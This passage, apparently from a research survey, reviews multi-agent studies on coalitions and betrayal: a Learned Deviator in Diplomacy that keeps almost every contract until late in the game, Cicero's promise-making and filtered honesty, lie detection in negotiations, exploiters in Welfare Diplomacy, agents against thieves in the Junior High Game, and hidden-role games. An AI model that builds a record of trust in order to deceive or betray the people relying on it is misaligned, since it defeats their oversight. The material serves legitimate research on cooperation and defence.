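Conditional Deviators are easy to punish because they cheat for even a slight gain, which often provokes retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore created a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from cheating is above one threshold while the danger of retaliation is below another. After that, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

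The measure of danger combines two quantities. With $V_i$ for the deviator's chance of winning and $V_j$ for that of its strongest contract partner, it is:

$$\psi=\min\left(V_j,\ 1-V_i-V_j\right)$$

The first quantity is small when even the strongest partner is too weak to do much harm. The second is small when the deviator and that partner are far more likely to win than anyone else, as when their chances are 60% and 35% and the others share the remaining 5%. The partner then already has strong reason to attack the deviator, so a betrayal adds little to the danger.

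The researchers looked for the best thresholds by trying many combinations in games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents, with more than 40,000 games per combination. The best Learned Deviator won 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. These differences are relative, so if every game has a single winner, a 1.7% advantage is only about a quarter of a percentage point, or one extra win in roughly 400 games.

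| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a betrayal that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Punishment therefore made the deviator keep almost all of its contracts, but the few it broke were important. It won more than half of the games in which it cheated, compared with one in seven for an average player. Cheating did not cause all of those wins, since the deviator waited until it was already in a strong position. But before the decisive betrayal, a partner judging it by its record would have seen almost nothing except kept promises.

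Punishment could not stop these late betrayals because agents can punish a betrayal only in the turns that remain after it. An agent that deviates early for a small gain can be punished for many turns, but one that deviates near the end faces few, or none if the betrayal wins the game. Aumann's result that repetition can deter betrayal assumes a game that never ends.

The punishers also have a reason to stop, because punishing a deviator lowers their own chance of winning, and more so as the number of deviators grows. When Kramár and colleagues considered what would happen if Sanctioning Agents could themselves learn to cheat or stop punishing, they found that a population of such agents was only close to an equilibrium, so learning could slowly erode the defence. They suggest that playing many games against the same opponents, or keeping records of each player's reputation, might help preserve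 it.

In these experiments, the deviator learned only two numbers, and every other agent's strategy was fixed. The results show how well a deviator can do against a given set of punishers, but not that independent learners would discover punishment, or keep using it, unless a designer built it in.

### Learning without messages

The agents that Kramár and colleagues used came from earlier work on Diplomacy without messages. Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate human players, then improved it through self-play. One copy of the imitation-trained version won 97.8% of its games against six copies of a simple program called GreedyBot.

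Players in this version of the game can still communicate through their orders. They can offer an alliance by supporting another player's unit, and even an impossible order can carry a message. Paquette and colleagues therefore gave DipNet the current positions and the previous turn's orders, encoded to show who had supported whom and against whom. They found that one turn of history was enough to infer the current relationships between the powers.

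*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) introduced the training method behind Kramár and colleagues' agents. Most versions of its agent scored about 25% when playing alone against six copies of DipNet, where an equal share among the seven players would be 14%.

Self-play was less reliable with human partners. Researchers at Meta had trained an agent that was better than any human at two-player versions of Diplomacy, but it did poorly in games with several people because it had learned habits that did not fit what potential human allies expected. Allies have to understand what a player's moves mean, which isn't necessary when the player only has to beat an opponent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus, a later Meta agent for the version without messages, moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which human players would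 often take as an act of war.

### Cicero

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first agent to reach human level in the full game of Diplomacy, with negotiation in ordinary English. Cicero combined a planning system with a language model trained on almost 13 million messages from human games (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

Cicero begins by predicting what each player will do. One model, trained on human games, predicts the player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. This prediction is called the anchor, $\tau_i$. The planner then assumes that player $i$ wants a policy $\pi_i$ that earns a high reward but stays close to the anchor:

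$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected reward when the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from the anchor. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more the planner predicts that people will act as their messages and human habits suggest, rather than do whatever earns them the most reward.

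Cicero has no separate step for deciding whether a message is a lie. A promise changes the anchor, but it affects the final prediction less if the player would gain by breaking it. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero pulls back its fleet and moves its armies away from the coast. If England sends a hostile reply, Cicero prepares for an attack. If England agrees on condition that Cicero vacate two important positions, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because the full proposal would leave it too exposed.

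The planner also controls what Cicero writes. To train the language model, the researchers labelled each human message with its intent, meaning the orders that the sender and recipient seemed most likely to give after it. The model that produced these labels learned only from turns in which players appeared to be honest about their orders. The language model then learned to write messages that matched a given intent.

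During a game, the intent contains the orders Cicero currently plans to give. For the recipient, it contains the orders that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly agree to. Cicero therefore proposes moves it expects to make, but it revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it may later abandon a move it sincerely promised. A filter also limits its honesty by blocking messages that would hurt its prospects, such as a warning to a player about an attack.

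Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero modeled conversation only in terms of the current turn, and did not model how a message might affect a relationship many turns later. It therefore did not account for its reputation when choosing whether to keep a promise.

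### Did Cicero win by strategy or persuasion?

High scores alone do not show that Cicero was good at forming alliances, so in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate its negotiating from its tactics.

The first experiment consisted of 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal English, messages containing only information about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained a player only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, which could easily be due to chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

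Kramár and colleagues' negotiators benefited much more from talking than copies of Cicero did, but they did so under binding contracts that specified exact joint orders. Copies of Cicero could only exchange promises that either side was free to break. The copies may also have predicted one another well enough without promises.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which two to four human players faced copies of Cicero. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them, but Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. Better evidence of its strength is that, for all seven powers, it finished with more supply centres on average than humans playing the same power. It averaged 7.9 centres to the humans' 1.0 as Austria, but only 4.1 to 3.9 as Italy.

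To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it, and a commitment as broken if a player did not make a promised move. A language-processing program extracted the promised and suggested moves from the messages.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
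|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people, although both tried equally often per message. Cicero seemed to keep its word more often than people did, but this result is less certain because it relies on a program that detects broken commitments. When experts checked a sample, only about half of the broken commitments the program had flagged were real, and it had missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It also could not detect false promises of a general alliance, because they don't mention a specific move.

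The human players also marked their own lies, recording 273 to Cicero and 45 to other people. These made up about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they thought it would not hold a grudge. A player known to forgive is a tempting target, and Kramár and colleagues' honest negotiators were tempting targets too.

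People were poor judges of honesty. They suspected 14% of Cicero's messages and 7% of those from other humans. Of the 162 human messages they suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies. A coalition that relied on these suspicions would mostly have rejected honest partners.

The evidence suggests that Cicero won mainly through better tactics. The researchers did not test a silent Cicero against people, so negotiation may still have helped it in those games. The games were also short, with 14 movement turns of only ten minutes each, which left little time to build a relationship.

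### Detecting a false offer

Later work used Cicero's planning system to look for lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a deceptive offer tends to look too good to be true. Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to make the moves $\hat a_i$ and promises to make $\hat a_j$ in return. Without the offer, $i$ would have played $a_i$, and $j$ may secretly plan $a_j$. Cicero's estimates of future reward, $u_i$ and $u_j$, then give three warning signs:

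$$\text{Bait}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)$$

$$\text{Switch}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)$$

$$\text{Edge}=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)$$

The bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the promise is true. The switch is what it loses if it accepts and the promise is false. The edge is what the proposer gains if the recipient believes the lie. For example, suppose Italy has a 15% chance of winning if it ignores Austria's offer and Austria does as it promised. Accepting raises this to 20% if Austria keeps its word but lowers it to 8% if Austria attacks. The bait is then 5 points (20 − 15) and the switch is 12 (20 − 8).

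An honest offer can also have all three signs, because any alliance worth joining is likely to expose its members to some risk. The method therefore gives a classifier the text of the message as well as the three values. In 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies, the classifier caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm. In that case, Germany would have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise.

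A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught just over half of the lies when asked to judge the messages directly, but it flagged 45.5% of all messages, and more than nine in ten of its warnings were false. The new method's warnings were much more reliable, but the messages it did not flag were only slightly less likely than average to be lies. Of those 980 messages, 61 were lies, or 6%, compared with 8% of all messages. Two thirds of the lies it missed contained no specific proposal for it to evaluate. In a larger collection that included games with Cicero, about 73% of its warnings were correct.

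Such a tool could help a player question a suspicious offer, but it could not prove that an ally was loyal. It also estimates the proposer's likely orders only at the time of the offer, so it could miss a partner that makes an honest promise and later changes its plans. Detection may matter beyond specially trained agents, since *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose language models also make and break promises in the game.

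### Does a single winner exaggerate betrayal?

Diplomacy may make alliances look more fragile than they are in other settings. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) points out that standard Diplomacy is zero-sum, so the seven players can never all gain together. Unless its members settle for a draw, an alliance has to end before anyone can win. Skill at the game therefore includes skill at deceiving and betraying others.

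Their version changes three rules. Each winter, players receive one welfare point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of units they have. A player with five centres and two units earns three points that year. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and players try to maximize their own points, with no overall winner. Everyone can now gain by disarming, but disarming may tempt a player's neighbours to attack.

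Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be an equilibrium in a simplified version with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, and they all disband their units at the end of an agreed year. If a player breaks the agreement, the others seize its centres. Everyone earns more points if they disarm earlier.

The one exception is that the agreement can fail if the players disarm two years before the final year. In a ten-year game, a player could rebuild its forces after the eighth year and take undefended centres before the others had time to retaliate. The Learned Deviator exploited the same weakness in the standard game, so removing the single prize does not remove the danger of a known ending.

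Language models from 2023, which were given the rules and instructions but not trained for the game, captured far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard version. This may be partly because players who disband their units have fewer left to attack with. But the difference still supports the view that the standard rules encourage conflict that players would otherwise avoid.

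The peaceful players were still easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an agent that behaved peacefully until the others had largely disarmed or three game years had passed. It then used a policy trained on standard Diplomacy to seize centres, and finally disarmed to collect points. A single such agent could profit at the others' expense. The other players kept disarming beside an obviously aggressive neighbour, believed its peaceful messages and failed to organize a joint defence.

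Games with a single winner therefore exaggerate how often allies need to betray each other. When everyone can do well together, allies have less reason to break up their coalition, but they still need to be able to recognize defectors and prevent them from gaining by defecting.

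## Can self-interested agents learn to unite against an openly hostile group?

The deviators in Diplomacy did best when they kept their promises until late in the game. An enemy that attacks openly from the start is easier to recognize, and everyone it threatens has a reason to resist. *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* (Skaggs, Richards and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents with separate rewards would learn to resist such an enemy together.

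### The Junior High Game

The test uses the Junior High Game, in which each player tries to become as popular as possible. In the ten-player version, everyone starts with a popularity of 100 and has 20 tokens to use each round. A player can keep a token, give it to another player or use it to attack one. All players decide at the same time, and tokens from more popular players have more effect.

With the settings that Skaggs and colleagues chose, their equations reduce to a simple rule, as long as nobody's popularity hits zero. If $P_i$ is player $i$'s popularity, its popularity in the next round is:

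$$P_i' = 0.8\,P_i + 0.2\,V_i$$

$V_i$ is the total effect on player $i$ of the tokens used in this round. A player with popularity $P$ that keeps all its tokens adds $0.95P$ to its total. If it gives them all to another player, it adds $1.3P$ to the recipient's total and nothing to its own. If it attacks with all of them, it adds at most $1.6P$ to its total and takes the same amount from the victim's. If it splits its tokens between several uses, each use counts in proportion to its share of the tokens.

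A player who keeps everything therefore loses 1% of its popularity per round and falls from 100 to about 74 in 30 rounds. Two equally popular players who give each other all their tokens gain 6% per round, which would take them past 500 in the same time. A player who attacks a defenceless victim gains 12% per round, and one who gives everything and gets nothing back loses 20% per round.

Each player sees only the tokens it sends or receives, but everyone's popularity is public, as is a running record of how much each player has helped or harmed every other. A victim's friends can therefore work out who attacked it.

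Skaggs and colleagues describe a game between seven experienced human players who had split into a group of four and a group of three by the ninth round. The members of each group gave tokens to one another and became more popular. In round 13, a member of the smaller group attacked a member of the larger one, who retaliated in the next round with help from friends. The smaller group did not fight together as well, and by round 17 it was powerless. One of the winners then began keeping most of their own tokens while the other three went on trading, and two of those three eventually attacked that player.

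### Why two attackers succeed where one fails

Kept tokens also act as a shield. Let $D_k$ be player $k$'s popularity multiplied by the fraction of its tokens that it keeps. Let $A_k$ be the strength of the attack on it, which is the sum of each attacker's popularity multiplied by the fraction of its tokens that it uses against $k$. The attackers' tokens then have an effect of:

$$c_k = 1.6\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{D_k}{A_k}\right)$$

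Suppose a victim with a popularity of 100 keeps all its tokens, and one attacker, also at 100, uses all of its own against it. The victim's kept tokens form a shield as strong as the attack, so the attack has no effect. The victim falls to 99, as it would have without the attack, and the attacker drops to 80 because it has wasted its tokens.

If a second attacker of the same strength joins, the attack is twice as strong as the shield and has half its full effect. The victim drops to 67 and each attacker to 96. The attackers would have done better that round by keeping their tokens, but the victim's shield is now weaker. If all three continue, the victim has about 26 left after the second round and nothing after the third, when each attacker is back up to 104.

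A player therefore cannot rely on its own shield against two attackers working together. The same rule helps defenders, who can combine to break an enemy's shield that none of them could break alone.

### Agents that look for a community

Skaggs and colleagues' agents are called CABs (for Community-Aware Behavior). To choose its moves, a CAB first uses the record of help and harm to work out which players belong together. It then decides which group it wants to be in, considering changes such as moving to another group, adding or dropping one member, or merging two groups. It prefers a group that fits existing ties, has the strength it wants, gives it a prominent position, and has members who give to it and to one another.

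In the third step, the agent decides how many tokens to keep for protection and whether to attack. It may attack to avenge itself, to defend a friend, or without provocation to weaken a rival group. It divides the remaining tokens among the members of its chosen community, partly based on how well each has reciprocated.

Thirty numbers control these choices, with separate sets for when the agent is poor, middling or rich. A genetic algorithm tunes these numbers. It starts with random agents, lets them play 200 games, and creates a new generation by combining and slightly altering the numbers of the most successful agents. After 200 generations, the best agents go on to the tests. An agent's numbers do not change during a game, so learning takes place between generations.

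In 18 games with 24 experienced players, agents evolved in this way finished slightly less popular than the humans on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The agents attacked much less, using fewer than one token in a thousand to do so, while people used about one in 12. They also held back when their friends were attacked. In one game, a person attacked a player who had a human friend and an agent friend, and only the human friend retaliated.

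### Two thieves against eight agents

Skaggs and colleagues tested the agents' defences against a simple program for a hostile group, whose members they call Conspiring Autonomous Thieves. In the first round, each thief keeps all its tokens so that the other thieves can recognise it. From then on, the thieves pick the weakest player outside their group, calculate how many tokens they need to reduce its popularity to zero, and keep the rest. If they find no suitable victim, they keep all their tokens.

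Eight community-aware agents then faced two thieves for 30 rounds. The table shows the average final popularity under five conditions.

| How the agents got their settings | Agents | Thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved from random settings, without thieves | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved from random settings, with thieves | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Set by hand to defend friends | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Evolved from the hand-set values, without thieves | 9.4 | 144.9 |
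| Evolved from the hand-set values, with thieves | 19.6 | 125.1 |

Agents trained without thieves lost almost everything. Those trained with thieves learned to keep all their tokens, and finished close to the 74 that this strategy would bring in a game without attacks. The thieves gained nothing, but the agents had protected themselves separately and given up the benefits of trade.

The hand-set agents did far better by retaliating against anyone who attacked their friends. In a typical game, several lost much of their popularity at first, but all survived, beat the thieves and then prospered by trading. According to a later paper's list of their settings, they made no unprovoked attacks. They also did not punish a player for attacking one of their friends if the friend had started the fight and the response was proportionate. Without that exception, one act of revenge could easily lead to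 another.

### Why evolution abandoned the defence

The hand-set agents show that the design allows a successful joint defence, but agents lost that defence as they evolved, even when they started from those settings and trained against thieves. They ended up doing worse than agents that had learned to keep their tokens. Skaggs and colleagues attribute the loss to selecting each agent for its own success, which pushed agents away from attacking others.

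The rules of the game show how this can happen. Suppose a thief has reached a popularity of 150 and is keeping all its tokens. Four agents, each with a popularity of 100, use all their tokens to attack it. The attack has 62.5% of its full effect, and the thief falls to about 69 in one round. The attackers stay at 100, while two other agents that trade with each other rise to 106 and benefit just as much from the thief's defeat. An agent that attacked alone would have fallen to 80.

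Every agent with a willing trading partner would therefore prefer to leave the fighting to others, as in the game with three defenders. The settings that make an agent trade during the attack then spread to the next generation, until the attack fails because too few agents join it. A mutant that starts defending its friends again does badly, because it fights alone. This problem is worst when the thief has a strong shield. A thief that has used all its tokens to attack has no shield, and retaliating against it can be more profitable than trading.

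Skaggs and Crandall (2026), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, found that aggression can also survive among agents that do retaliate. They chose a set of fixed strategies for the Junior High Game, let the more successful ones become more common, and studied which could spread from a small group of newcomers to a whole population.

The results depended on what the agents could observe. When they could see only how society as a whole was doing, keeping every token beat every other strategy. When they could track their own dealings with each player, strategies that reciprocated help did well. So did a parasite strategy, which used all its tokens to attack one victim until the victim was too weak to be worth robbing, and then chose another. Parasites settled at 30% to 40% of the population. The other agents could retaliate for attacks on themselves but could not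 see attacks on anyone else.

When agents could also see how others treated one another, cooperation became the norm, helped by something like mutual protection. In some populations, however, agents benefited from occasionally exploiting weaker players, and societies dominated by exploiters were often the most productive. Seeing who helps whom lets a coalition defend its members, but it also lets an aggressor identify players nobody will defend.

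### Fear, chat and training among copies

In *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* (2026), Kretchmer and Crandall tried three ways to help community-aware agents learn to unite. They gave some agents a measure of fear, let some exchange messages, and changed the peers that agents evolved with.

An agent's fear of a group $G$ is:

$$F_G=\tfrac14\left(\theta_a F_G^{\text{aggression}}+\theta_s F_G^{\text{size}}+\theta_g F_G^{\text{growth}}+\theta_c F_G^{\text{contagion}}\right)$$

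The first term measures how much of the group members' influence on other players was harmful. The second and third measure how much stronger the group is than the agent's own group, and how much faster it is growing. The last counts how often other players have said they are afraid of the group. Evolution sets the four weights $\theta$ and the level of fear that triggers a response. An agent whose fear reaches that level attacks if it expects enough others to join in. Otherwise, it may keep its tokens or carry on as before.

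Agents with chat can propose groups, announce how they will use their tokens, accuse others, express fear, and agree or disagree. They also keep a trust score for every player. The score rises when a promised gift arrives and falls when it does not. An accusation from a third player also lowers it, especially if the agent trusts the accuser.

The third change was to training. In the original method, agents evolve by playing with random peers from the gene pool, the current collection of settings. Kretchmer and Crandall also evolved agents among copies of themselves, or in groups that were half copies and half random peers. Every training game included two thieves.

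Combining these options gave 12 kinds of agent. Kretchmer and Crandall tested each in 100 games of eight agents against two thieves and 100 games of ten agents with no thieves. The players came from the 25 best sets of evolved settings, so agents trained among copies did not necessarily play with exact copies in the tests. The table shows the agents' average final popularity.

| Abilities | Thieves: random peers | Thieves: half copies | Thieves: copies | No thieves: random peers | No thieves: half copies | No thieves: copies |
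|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81 | 136 | 149 | 123 | 240 | 283 |
| Chat | 85 | 153 | 181 | 119 | 226 | 265 |
| Fear | 73 | 135 | 147 | 131 | 225 | 243 |
| Fear and chat | 96 | 160 | 176 | 143 | 218 | 255 |

The choice of training peers mattered most. Without fear or chat, agents trained among copies of themselves finished with a popularity of 149 against thieves, compared with 81 for those trained among random peers. Chat raised the first group's score to 181. Fear alone made no significant difference, but fear and chat together slightly helped agents trained among random peers.

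All 12 kinds of agent reduced at least 93% of the thieves to a popularity below 5. Agents with fear and chat that had trained among random peers had the highest rate, 99.5%, but they finished with a popularity of only 96 because they kept nearly three quarters of their tokens. Agents with chat but no fear that had trained among copies stood out because they could defeat the thieves and still trade. They kept only a third of their tokens and gave away most of the rest.

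Even so, in a typical game between thieves and agents that had trained among copies of themselves without fear or chat, the thieves ruined two agents before the others struck back and eliminated them. Most of the survivors then prospered together, but one lost the support of the main group.

Training among copies also worked best when there were no thieves. Agents trained among random peers were still cautious in these games, keeping 62% of their tokens when they had neither fear nor chat. Chat no longer helped agents trained among copies and may have slightly reduced their scores, so it seems to have been useful mainly for organizing a defence.

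### Two versions of the thieves

After training with thieves, the older evolved agents did about equally well in both studies, averaging 71.5 in Skaggs and colleagues' tests and 71.8 in Kretchmer and Crandall's. The thieves' results differed, with an average of 65.3 in the first study and 0.39 in the second.

The likely reason is that the thieves behaved differently. Skaggs and colleagues' thieves kept the tokens they did not need for an attack, while those Kretchmer and Crandall describe use every token to attack whenever they have a victim. Such a thief loses 20% of its popularity in any round when its attack fails completely, and 25 such rounds would reduce its popularity from 100 to less than 0.4. It also has no shield, so any retaliation hits it with full force.

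The later thieves were therefore probably easier to beat once their victims had learned to defend themselves. The hand-set agents' 262 and the best evolved agents' 181 come from different studies, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of how much the evolved agents could still improve. But the later agents did not match the earlier result, even though their enemies were probably more reckless.

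### Enemies that become dangerous only once strong

Kretchmer and Crandall also tested their agents alongside players whose hostility was less obvious. They used agents from *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2026), which tuned community-aware agents to play like people. The tuning produced 100 sets of settings that reflected the variety of human play. When eight experienced players tried to tell these agents from humans, they were right 56.7% of the time, about the same as guessing.

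The human-like agents eliminated only about half of the thieves, and in many games the thieves eliminated the agents one by one. But the agents could be dangerous to more peaceful players.

In games with five human-like agents and five agents that had trained among copies of themselves without fear or chat, the human-like agents finished with an average popularity of 321 and the others with 200. In many games, all the agents gained popularity together. In others, one or more human-like agents grew strong through cooperation and then eliminated the agents trained among copies, along with some of the other human-like agents. Kretchmer and Crandall never saw one of their own agents turn on the others like this.

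Chat almost closed the gap. The agents trained among copies averaged 230, and the human-like agents averaged 244. Only the agents trained among copies could chat, which gave them a way to coordinate that their rivals lacked.

Kretchmer and Crandall designed the fear mechanism partly for this danger, since it can respond to a group's size and growth before the group attacks anyone. However, the agents that evolved did not use it this way. The thieves in training began attacking in the second round, so agents could succeed by reacting to aggression and had little need to respond to a peaceful neighbour that was growing stronger. Like the Learned Deviator in Diplomacy, the human-like agents became a threat only when they were in a strong position, though nobody had trained them to wait.

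Kretchmer and Crandall conclude that the best defence is to prevent any player from becoming too strong. This is hard to do fairly because it means withholding help from, or even attacking, a player that has done nothing wrong. Many players that grew strong in these games remained good partners, and a coalition that treated them all as enemies would lose the benefits of trading with them.

### Does training among copies create loyalty?

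Kretchmer and Crandall's agents have separate rewards and each tries to maximize its own popularity, but training among copies changes what evolution selects for. Let $u(g,h)$ be the average popularity of an agent with settings $g$ whose peers all have settings $h$. When agents train among random peers, evolution favours settings that do well against whatever the others are doing. When they train among copies, it favours settings with a high value of:

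$$u(g,g)$$

This is the average popularity of a whole group that behaves the same way. In the earlier example, an agent that trades while others attack the thief does better than the attackers. But if all its peers are copies of it, they also trade instead of attacking and the thief survives, so the settings that encourage free-riding score badly. In effect, the copies train as a team with a shared reward.

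Because the agents have separate rewards, they are loyal to the coalition in the relevant sense only if they are in a Nash equilibrium, with $u(g',g)\le u(g,g)$ for any other settings $g'$. Training among copies does not check this, and neither do Kretchmer and Crandall's tests, in which no agent can change its settings to exploit the others. The human-like agents' higher scores suggest that other strategies can exploit agents trained among copies, though those games had five human-like agents rather than a single defector. Skaggs and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt the agents' loyalty, because their hand-set defence also worked well until evolution began selecting agents for individual success.

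The learners that Weis and colleagues trained only against each other ended up defecting. Each had its own policy and updated it from its own reward, so when one became more generous, the other did not automatically do the same. In training among copies, every change applies to the whole group at once. Familiar partners are therefore not enough to produce cooperation, and the shared settings seem to have made the difference in the Junior High Game.

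Training among copies is a way to avoid the loyalty problem, and it may be a good one if a single designer controls all the members. The agents did not need to be identical after training, since agents with different settings from the best 25 still worked together. But if each member has its own designer, every designer can gain by supplying an agent that leaves the fighting to the others. That situation is much closer to training among random peers.

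### What a scripted enemy cannot test

The thieves follow the same fixed program in training and in the tests. They identify themselves in the first round and always attack the weakest player. An agent may have learned to beat this program without learning much about how to recognize or resist other enemies.

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, warn about this problem in multi-agent learning generally. Agents that seem to improve may only be becoming "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior". Their tests therefore let agents practise in an environment without limit, then place them with players they have never met. These unfamiliar players are a minority in some tests and a majority in others.

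In Kretchmer and Crandall's work, the human-like agents come closest to an adversary that learns, and the games with them revealed a weakness that the games with thieves had not. But neither the human-like agents nor the thieves adapted to the coalition. An adversary that learns could look for predictable habits in the coalition and exploit them.

The thieves also leave the agents' messages and friendships largely untested. They are programmed only to make decisions about tokens, so they never make false accusations, pretend to be afraid or promise gifts they don't send. An agent that trusts a player less after an accusation might be easy to turn against a loyal friend. A thief could also try to buy off one of the defenders, since the Junior High Game already allows it to give tokens to one coalition member while attacking another.

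## Can an honest majority win when it does not know who the traitors are?

The thieves in the Junior High Game gave themselves away in the first round. In a hidden-role game, a few traitors who know one another take part in the honest majority's discussions and votes.

Mafia, or Werewolf, is one of the simplest examples. Each night the mafiosi secretly kill a villager, and each day all surviving players, including the mafiosi, discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate someone. The game ends when one side has no players left. The villagers have little evidence except what players say and how they vote.

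In five-player Avalon, three players are loyal and two are spies. Each round, a leader proposes two or three players for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, each player on the mission secretly chooses whether it should succeed or fail. Loyal players must choose success, but a single spy can make the mission fail. Everyone then learns how many players chose failure, but not which ones. The loyal side wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failures.

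Many versions add Merlin, a loyal player who knows who the spies are. If the loyal side completes three missions, the spies can still win by guessing which player is Merlin. Merlin therefore has to help the others without making his role obvious.

### Two selves for every player

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first rigorous definition of the best an honest majority can do in such games. It splits each player into an honest self and a traitorous self, and which one acts depends on whether the player turns out to be honest. Both selves use the same name, so the others can see that a message came from player 3, but not which self wrote it.

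Splitting each player into an honest self and a traitorous self turns a game with unknown teams into one with fixed teams. A five-player game then has ten players, five honest and five traitorous, although only one self of each original player acts in any particular game. When a single attacker controls all the traitors, such as a hacker who has taken over several computers in a network, Carminati and colleagues merge the traitorous selves into one adversary, leaving six players.

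The honest selves can now look for a team-maxmin equilibrium, as an ordinary team would. Carminati and colleagues call the result a hidden-role equilibrium. Its policies cover messages as well as moves. Before each move, players can exchange as many rounds of messages as the honest side chooses. Every message arrives on time and identifies its sender. Communication is either public, where everyone reads every message, or private, where two players can also exchange messages that nobody else can read, though the others can see that they are in contact.

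### Why the honest side commits first

In this definition, the honest players commit to their policies first, and the traitors respond knowing those policies fully. This order matters a great deal here, although it would not in a two-player zero-sum game.

If the traitors had to commit to their policies first, the honest players could then agree to begin the game by announcing a long random passphrase. The traitors could not change their policies to repeat it, so the first round would expose them all unless they made an extremely lucky guess. Carminati and colleagues proved that in this case, with private messages, the honest side would do as well as if everyone had known the teams from the start. When the honest players commit first, the traitors know the passphrase and can repeat it.

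The honest players cannot use a coordination device either, because it would have to send a secret signal to them alone, and nobody knows who they are until the game assigns the roles. If a signal did reach only the honest players, they could use it as a passphrase to identify one another.

Even a small amount of shared information can expose a traitor. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, three players draw cards, two marked "honest" and one "traitor". They talk, then elect a player by majority vote, and that player's side wins. The traitor can behave exactly like an honest player, so the honest side wins at most two thirds of the time.

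Now suppose the honest cards carry the letters A and B, and each honest player announces its letter. If the traitor also announces A, there are two As and one B, so the player who announced B must be honest. If the traitor announces neither letter, the other two players must both be honest. The honest side can now win every time, because each honest player knows that its partner holds the other letter.

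### A mediator that nobody has to trust

Finding the honest side's best plan is usually very hard, as it is for ordinary teams. Carminati and colleagues' main theorem shows that an algorithm can compute the honest side's exact value in polynomial time if the number of players stays constant as the game grows, players can send private messages, and the traitors make up less than half of the group and act as a single player.

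The first step of the proof adds a mediator whom everyone knows to be honest. The honest players lose nothing by using the mediator in a very simple way. At every step of the game:

1. Each honest player privately reports what it has observed.
2. The mediator privately recommends an action to every player, because it does not know who the traitors are.
3. The honest players follow their recommendations.

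The traitors can lie in their reports and ignore their recommendations. But a report that no honest player could have sent would expose its sender, so only a limited number of lies are useful. The game therefore becomes a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the adversary. If the original game has $|H|$ positions and at most $k$ traitors, the new one has at most $|H|^{k+1}$ positions. With two traitors, a game with 1,000 positions grows to at most a billion. Efficient methods for solving two-player games already exist.

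The second step replaces the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets a group calculate something from its members' private information while each member learns only its own result. The technique splits secrets into pieces held by different players. Any majority of the players can reconstruct a secret even if the others lie about their pieces, but a minority can learn nothing from the pieces it holds.

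The players can therefore store the mediator's memory in pieces and do its calculations together. Traitors can still lie about their own observations, as they could to a real mediator, but they cannot read or corrupt anything else. The chance of failure is exponentially small, even if the traitors have unlimited computing power. So the honest players only need to be a majority, and don't have to find one person they can all trust.

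Without private messages, the problem is NP-hard. It is also hard if the traitors do not act together, because the algorithm can no longer treat them as a single opponent. If the traitors had limited computing power, encryption could create private channels out of public ones, but people around a table cannot do the calculations in their heads. For games with only public messages, Carminati and colleagues do not know whether any algorithm can find the value in finite time.

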